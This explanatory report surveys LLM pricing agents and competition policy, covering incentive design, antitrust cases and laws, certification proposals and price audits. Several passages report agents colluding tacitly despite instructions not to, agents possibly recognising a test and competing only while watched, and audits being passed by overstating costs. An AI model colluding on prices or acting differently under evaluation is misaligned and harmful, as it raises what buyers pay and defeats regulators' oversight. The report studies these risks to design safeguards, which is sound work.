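With two groups, the disagreement term has no effect and the formula is simple. Suppose there are two models, and the groups make up 70% and 30% of the population. If attention and diversity count equally, the models give the groups weights of 0.7 and 0.3. If attention counts twice as much as diversity, the weights become 0.9 and 0.1, and above 2.5 times as much, the smaller group gets zero weight. With eleven models, counting attention twice as much would give weights of 0.54 and 0.46, because models avoid crowding into the same group. A platform could therefore protect the smaller group by rewarding diversity.

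In their calculations with real opinion data, Wang and colleagues found that groups with moderate opinions were the least likely to be ignored. They call this the "tyranny of the middle", but their utility function helps to produce it. The disagreement term is meant to stop a model from contradicting itself, but it also penalizes a model that follows only one group, in proportion to how much that group disagrees with the others. If three groups disagree equally, the penalty is 2 units for following one group and only 1.33 for following all three equally.

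Wang and colleagues also report that reasoning models exclude groups more often. Across a range of coefficients, the formula gave a group a weight below 0.05 in 4.5% of cases for a reasoning version of Qwen3-4B, compared with 0.5% for the ordinary version. These figures leave out settings in which no equilibrium gives every group some weight. The published rates imply that such settings made up about 55% of the total for the ordinary model and 10% for the reasoning model. Wang and colleagues regard exclusion as inevitable in these settings, so counting them could reverse the comparison. The reasoning version of a 7-billion-parameter model also excluded groups more often, and the omitted shares were similar for that model's two versions.

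Wang and colleagues trained models to imitate each group, then calculated what agents with the assumed utility would do, so no model chose any of these weights.

### When agents respond differently than predicted

All of these methods depend on a model of how agents respond. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, the payment of 2 per player is calculated for players who care only about their own payoffs. If each player also gives the other's payoff a weight of θ, as in the model by Yao and colleagues, the payment needed to make cooperation worthwhile becomes 2 − 3θ.

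| Weight on the other's payoff (θ) | Payment per player | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 3.5 | 7 |
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.67 or more | 0 | 0 |

A designer who assumes θ = 0 overpays agents that are already inclined to cooperate and underpays agents that want to beat each other. Paying each player 3.5 would work for every row of the table, but the total of 7 is more than the 4 that cooperation adds to the players' payoffs.

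Agents may also respond to things that the calculation leaves out. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) tested different ways of presenting an auction to LLM bidders and measured how far their bids were from what the item was worth to them. Showing the payoffs as a tree cut the average gap from $3.20 to $1.29, while telling the bidders to be risk-averse increased it to $4.71. The improvement from the tree is not quite statistically significant after correction for the 20 interventions tested. Telling bidders to consider the worst case increased how often they talked about it from 2% to 43% of the time but hardly changed their bids, so a designer who checked only their reasoning would have thought that the instruction worked.

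A practical approach would be to calculate a rule, test it on the agents that firms use, and update the model of the agents' behaviour with the results. The test should last long enough for agents to finish adjusting and include attempts to exploit the rule, such as taking turns to collect a subsidy. The designer would also have to repeat the test when new language models are released, since they can change which rule works best.

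## Equilibria as an instrument of public policy

A public body that wanted pricing agents to settle at the competitive price would start without the advantages of a central bank that targets inflation, which knows the rate it wants, gets a monthly figure for the actual rate, and can change its interest rate by itself. Nobody publishes the competitive price of a hotel room, because it depends on hotels' costs and on how guests would react to prices that no hotel has charged. The methods for calculating incentives also assume a single designer, but in practice several organisations each control some of the rules.

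### Who controls what

| | What it can change | What it can observe | What it gains from lower prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | What is illegal, who has to prove it, and the penalties | Published prices, complaints and research | Support from voters, but opposition from sellers |
| Competition authority | Which markets it investigates, and what it demands of firms | Internal records and software, once it opens a case | Success in its official task |
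| Platform | Which sellers it admits, and what they can see about rivals | Every price and sale on its site, but not sellers' costs | Depends on its fees |
| Firm using the agent | The prompt, the records and the choice of model | Its own costs, sales and prompts | Usually nothing, since high prices raise its profit |
| Model developer | Training and terms of use | Requests sent through its service, possibly from competing sellers | Lower legal risk and a better reputation |

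The closest equivalent to an inflation target would be a target for one online marketplace, whose operator sees every sale and can change the rules quickly. But the operator may not want the lowest prices. Suppose a platform takes 10% of sellers' revenue in the standard pricing game. If this fee did not affect prices, the platform would collect 13.9 per period at the competitive price, 14.0 at the monopoly price and 14.8 at a price of 1.73, which is more than halfway from the competitive price to the monopoly price. A platform that competes with others for buyers has more reason to keep prices low.

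### What competition law prohibits

In the US, Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts read this as requiring an agreement, which the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, describes in *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc* (2026) as a "meeting of minds" or a "conscious commitment to a common scheme". Similar prices alone do not prove an agreement, because firms can arrive at them independently. Plaintiffs without direct evidence must also point to "plus factors", such as a motive to conspire or conduct against a firm's own interests.

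In that case, hotel guests allege that casino hotels in Atlantic City sent their current, non-public prices and occupancy rates to a pricing program from the software company Cendyn. The program allegedly combined the data to recommend room rates, which the hotels charged 90% of the time. A lower court dismissed the case because it saw no agreement among the hotels. The Third Circuit reversed that decision in July 2026, so the case can continue, but the guests still have to prove their allegations.

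According to Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026), this was the first federal appeals court to let an algorithmic price-fixing claim survive a motion to dismiss. Less than a year earlier, another appeals court had upheld the dismissal of a case about Cendyn and Las Vegas hotels. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) sees an emerging consensus that such claims can go ahead if competitors pooled non-public data, but not if they merely used the same software.

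Federal prosecutors make a similar distinction. Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026) reports that Justice Department official Daniel Glad advised companies to find out whether their pricing tools pool competitors' non-public information, and noted that in a criminal case the government must prove an agreement beyond a reasonable doubt. MLex's *US DOJ enforcer says Antitrust Division thinking on AI pricing conspiracies* (2026) reports that Glad had said in May 2026 that the department would keep focusing on language models that act as the hub of a pricing arrangement.

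California went further with *AB 325*, which took effect in January 2026. The law makes it illegal to use or distribute a "common pricing algorithm" as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, or to coerce someone to adopt the algorithm's recommended price. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Algorithmic Accountability* explains that the definition covers any method that two or more people use and that draws on competitor data to influence a price. An LLM pricing tool shared by two sellers could meet this definition even if it reads only public prices, but the sellers would break the law only if there was also a conspiracy or coercion.

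The law also makes it easier to bring a case. A complaint must make a conspiracy plausible, but it need not include facts that tend to rule out independent action. Morgan Lewis' *California Clarifies Antitrust Pleading Standard* (2025) notes that federal plaintiffs generally must plead such facts. It also reports that an early draft would have banned pricing algorithms that rely on competitors' non-public data, even without an agreement among sellers, but lawmakers dropped this provision.

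Other states have focused on rents. New York and Connecticut restrict rent-setting software, and New Jersey passed a similar law in July 2026 that takes effect a year later. DLA Piper's *From rent to retail* (2026) describes New Jersey's law as a ban on using algorithms or third parties to perform a "coordinating function" for landlords. Courts may not uphold all of these laws. PYMNTS's *Court Ruling Adds Constitutional Wrinkle to Algorithmic Pricing Debate* (2026) reports that a federal court blocked part of New York's law.

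The UK Competition and Markets Authority's *AI and collusion* (March 2026) treats using software to carry out an ordinary cartel agreement as clearly illegal. In one case, two poster sellers agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon and used pricing software to keep to the deal. Exchanging sensitive information through a shared algorithm can also be illegal. When separate algorithms simply react to each other, the main prohibition applies only if there is an agreement or a "concerted practice", a looser form of coordination between firms.

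The CMA recommends that firms using LLM pricing tools test how the tools react to different prompts and consider explicitly instructing them not to collude. The agency is investigating whether Hilton, IHG and Marriott shared sensitive data through a tool run by the data company CoStar, according to TLT's *CMA focus on AI, collusion and competition law*.

The main EU rule, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, likewise covers agreements and concerted practices. In its 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, the European Commission treats a pricing algorithm as under the control of the firm that uses it, so the firm cannot escape liability by blaming its software. But a firm may adapt independently to its competitors' public prices.

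### Why tacit collusion mostly falls outside the law

The GPT-4 agents that Fish and colleagues tested made no explicit agreement and shared no private data. If two real sellers used such agents, a US court would probably treat the result as lawful parallel pricing. California's law on common pricing algorithms would not apply if each seller had built its own tool. Paul Weiss' *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing Algorithms* quotes an assurance that firms with proprietary tools "remain unaffected".

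This would not necessarily change if the sellers used the same language model. If each seller's agent sends its own requests and the model keeps no data from one request to the next, nobody is pooling the sellers' data, even if both agents get the same advice.

Agents that talk to each other are harder to classify. In *Smart Agent-Based Modelling with LLMs*, Neves and Bussmann, two staff members of Brazil's competition authority, let pairs of agents chat between pricing decisions. Agents running Gemini 2.0 Flash ruled out explicit collusion, then told each other about planned price increases and discussed a range of $0.05 to $0.10 for the next increase. Neves and Bussmann ask whether such messages could be a concerted practice even though no person intended it.

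Yet English-speaking agents charged less when they could have these incriminating conversations. Their median price was about $6.80 when they could talk and $7.30 when they could not, in a market where the competitive price is $6 and the cartel price is $8. This was partly because the talking agents took about 150 rounds to settle above the competitive price. A court that looked only for communication would have had more evidence against the agents that charged buyers less.

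In a market investigation, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) may be able to remedy harm from coordination without establishing whether the firms had an understanding, or whether it was tacit or explicit. This comes closest to targeting the equilibrium itself.

### Certifying agents by their behaviour

Instead of looking for an agreement after the event, a legislature could require firms to test their agents beforehand. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, Riemer and colleagues propose this for agents that reason in writing before they make market decisions. The firm would have to show that its agent does not undermine competition. They leave the full design open but set four conditions:

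- Evaluators keep the tests off the public internet and change them often, so that developers cannot train for them.
- An agent passes only if its profits show no collusion and its prices are close to the competitive level. Both matter, because the small DeepSeek model sometimes combined high prices with low profits.
- Each agent faces copies of itself, known colluders and known competitors.
- The certificate covers one prompt template, and becomes void if the firm adds instructions, retrains the model or steers its activations.

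Reliable tests would need many runs. With the ordinary profit prompt, 20 runs of the small DeepSeek model gave an index of 0.44, with a margin of error of 0.14. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so reducing it to 0.05 would take about 150 runs for each market and type of opponent.

Riemer and colleagues answer four objections to certification. One is that simulated markets may not resemble real ones, where demand shifts, costs differ and new competitors appear. Their reply is that this objection would rule out learning from any simulation, and that collusion should be easier in real markets because they have predictable seasons and stable sets of competitors. The second claim is doubtful because their simulated market is already more stable than most real ones, with fixed demand, identical costs and the same two sellers for 300 periods. Keppo and colleagues also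 found that prices fell when sellers differed in patience or data.

Others may object that a stricter rule for software would be unfair, because people can collude tacitly without breaking the law. The reply is that the law tolerates tacit collusion because people find it hard to sustain and courts find it hard to verify. Another reason is that a court can hardly order a manager to ignore competitors' prices when setting their own, but it could order a firm to use a program that passes a test. This strengthens the case for treating agents differently. However, the reply assumes that agents are good at sustaining collusion, and only one of the nine prompted models that Tran and Yu tested punished price cuts.

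Existing law might also be enough, since courts already infer agreements from circumstantial evidence. Riemer and colleagues answer that agents can cause the same harm without leaving evidence of intent, and that high prices alone prove little because they can have innocent causes. Their answer is convincing for US law, including California's, but less so for the UK, where the CMA can act on coordination without proving intent.

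Finally, better technology or competition between AI vendors might solve the problem without regulation. The paper argues against this that its agents colluded despite instructions not to, and that sellers will prefer agents that raise profits. The point about sellers' preferences holds, but GPT-5.4 obeyed the same instruction not to collude. For capable models, a certificate would mainly confirm that the firm had included an instruction that works.

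An agent might also recognise a test, compete during it and collude afterwards. Riemer and colleagues compare this to the Volkswagen cars that reduced their emissions only during official tests. They suggest examining the model's activations for signs that it has recognised the test, which would require the developer's help if the model is closed. Reading the agents' written reasoning is no substitute, because Lee and Park found it to be an unreliable sign of collusion.

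### Testing preferences in a sandbox

In *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, Chen, Hansen and Lu propose a broader certificate, which they compare to the stress tests that regulators set for banks. An accredited evaluator would have the model play games that economists have long used with people, such as the prisoner's dilemma, to estimate the model's apparent preferences. It would then test the model in simulated markets and institutions. The evaluator would need access to the model, but not to its code or training data.

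Their example is GPT-4o. Its estimated guilt, meaning its dislike of earning more than the other player, was 0.67, compared with 0.24 for people. This may sound reassuring, but in a market it could help a cartel. In the standard pricing game, a price cut from the monopoly level can raise a seller's profit from 33.7 to 41.2 and leave its rival with 20.1. If guilt takes away 0.67 for each unit of the difference, the cut is worth only

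41.2 − 0.67 × (41.2 − 20.1) = 27.1,

so the seller keeps its price high even in a single period. With the human value of 0.24, the cut is worth 36.1 and the seller undercuts its rival.

Predictions like this are useful only if the estimates carry over to new settings. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4o's choices barely responded to payoffs, which makes any estimate of its preferences less reliable. Accounts of the pricing test also differ. Chen and colleagues say the version trained to be self-interested settled at the monopoly price when told to protect profits, while Lu and colleagues, who studied the same kind of agents, report that its prices were only moderately above the competitive level. So an evaluator would still have to test the agent in a market.

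The certificate would apply to what Chen and colleagues call a deployment envelope, consisting of the model version, system prompt, tools, field of use and the decisions the agent may make. A change to any of these could require a new test. If a developer passed and disclosed information about its training, courts would presume that it had not been negligent unless someone showed otherwise. A stricter version would require insurance for high-impact systems, which would give insurers a reason to demand good tests.

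This gives firms more reason to take part than a ban would, but it makes a weak test more harmful, because a firm whose agent passed and later overcharged buyers would be harder to sue than if the agent had never been tested. To prevent cheating, Chen and colleagues would vary the test's payoffs and descriptions so much that developers could not prepare for every case, and would treat any attempt to detect the test as a violation.

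### Auditing the prices that sellers charge

Auditing an agent's real sales avoids the question of whether it behaves the same way outside of testing. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes a statistical test of the data a seller's algorithm collects. An algorithm can gather enough data to pass if it sets nearly the best price for market conditions, but not if it has colluded on high prices.

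The test relies on calibrated regret. For each price the seller charged, an auditor asks how much more the seller would have earned by charging a different price on those occasions. This regret is high for members of a cartel and zero at the competitive price. The auditor does not need to know whether punishment, a fixed markup or a learning error kept the price high.

The original test required the algorithm to try every price with some probability, so that the data showed what each would have earned. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025) drop this requirement in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*. Their auditor calculates the highest regret compatible with the data. Rarely varying its price counts against a seller, because the data are then compatible with higher regret. They also show that comparing the seller's profit with that of the best single price is not enough, because an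 algorithm could pass that easier test even if a competitor had manipulated it into charging too much.

Hartline and colleagues also identify a serious weakness: a seller can pass by pretending to have higher costs. The demand formula shows how much the seller would have to exaggerate in the standard pricing game, where the true cost is 1.

| Price both sellers charge | Regret per period at the true cost | Claimed cost that makes the regret zero |
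|---|---|---|
| 1.473 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1.65 | 1.0 | 1.20 |
| 1.80 | 3.7 | 1.38 |
| 1.925 | 7.5 | 1.53 |

A full cartel would have to overstate its costs by 53%, which an accountant might notice. Sellers that charged 1.65 would need to overstate theirs by only 20%, and a firm with many products could do this by assigning more of its shared expenses to one of them. Audits therefore work best where costs are easy to check, for example when sellers buy the same goods from the same wholesaler.

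### When a policy changes the behaviour it relies on

In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas warned that a pattern observed under one policy may disappear under another, because people change their behaviour when the rules change. The Lucas critique applies to pricing agents in two ways. An agent may respond differently under a new rule, and the firm using it may replace it with another agent.

An authority might test the agents that sellers use today and find that a certain fine brings prices down to the competitive level. Once the fine is in force, sellers will keep the prompts and models that earn them the most after fines. The authority tested agents that sellers chose under the old rules, so its results may not hold for the agents they choose under the new ones.

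Lucas proposed basing predictions on things that stay the same when policy changes, such as people's preferences. Chen and colleagues propose tests that follow this idea, but an agent's preferences are easy to change. Training on a few hundred examples measurably changed GPT-4o's preferences. The seller's wish for profit is more stable. Before adopting a rule, an authority could therefore tune agents for profit under it and see what the most profitable ones do.

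Some of this adaptation may be tolerable. If certification allowed a profit index of up to 0.2, two sellers could each charge about 1.53 and pass. Their profit would be 10% above the competitive level, but buyers would pay only 4% more.

Model updates create a different problem, because a certificate is weak evidence about combinations that nobody has tested. With ten certified agents, there are 715 possible markets of four sellers. An eleventh agent adds 286 more, and testing each of them 150 times would take almost 43,000 runs, so evaluators would have to test a sample. Shapira and colleagues also found that a new model can change which rule works best even if nobody adopts the model.

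Prices can also fall too far. When Riemer and colleagues told the small DeepSeek model to minimise its price, it charged 1.318 and earned 15.0 per period instead of the competitive 22.3. If each firm had fixed costs of 18 per period, both would lose money. If one then left the market, the other could charge about 1.80 as the only seller. The CMA cites research in which LLM agents learned strategies for excluding competitors, so an authority that watched only for high prices could miss the start of a monopoly. A price target would therefore need a lower limit as well as an upper one.

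Measures against collusion could also damage useful cooperation. Agents that share a power grid or a delivery network need to react to one another and forgo short-term gains, as members of a cartel do. Training a general-purpose model to undercut its rivals could affect how it behaves in these roles. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that training a model to write insecure code made it behave worse in unrelated areas. Applying a requirement only to pricing agents would be less risky than applying it to the underlying model.

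### Whether to act on simulations

Nearly all the evidence about LLM pricing agents comes from simulations. The CMA cites studies of German petrol stations and online sellers as evidence from real markets, but those studies didn't involve language models. It also says researchers have reached no overall consensus.

Unlike market data, simulations let researchers set the costs and the demand, so they know the competitive price exactly. They can also repeat a market hundreds of times and change one thing at a time. Equally clear evidence from real markets might not arrive until the agents were already in wide use. By then collusion could be harming buyers, who pay 31% more under a full cartel in the standard pricing game.

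The argument against acting is that small details can change the result. When Neves and Bussmann translated their Gemini agents' prompts from English into Portuguese, the share of rounds with prices above the competitive level rose from 68% to 98%. With prompts that encouraged the agents to seek profit more actively, median prices were $7.30 in English and $8.30 in Portuguese. An authority in Brazil that relied on tests in English would have underestimated the problem. Another authority could make the opposite mistake and restrict agents that would have competed in its own market.

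An authority should need more evidence for a rule when a mistake would do more harm. Requiring firms to keep their prompts, price records and model versions is cheap and easy to reverse, and the existing simulations are enough to justify it. Those simulations can also help an authority decide which markets to examine first. Requiring a certificate for every pricing agent is harder to justify now, because small sellers might be unable to afford the tests and would lose a cheap way to compete with larger ones. A trial in markets with few sellers would show whether agents that pass the tests then charge less.

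Fining a firm requires evidence about that firm's own agent. An investigator could use the stored records to rebuild the market, then force a price cut to see how the agent reacts. This works only if the version of the model that the agent ran on is still available, so developers would have to keep old versions too.
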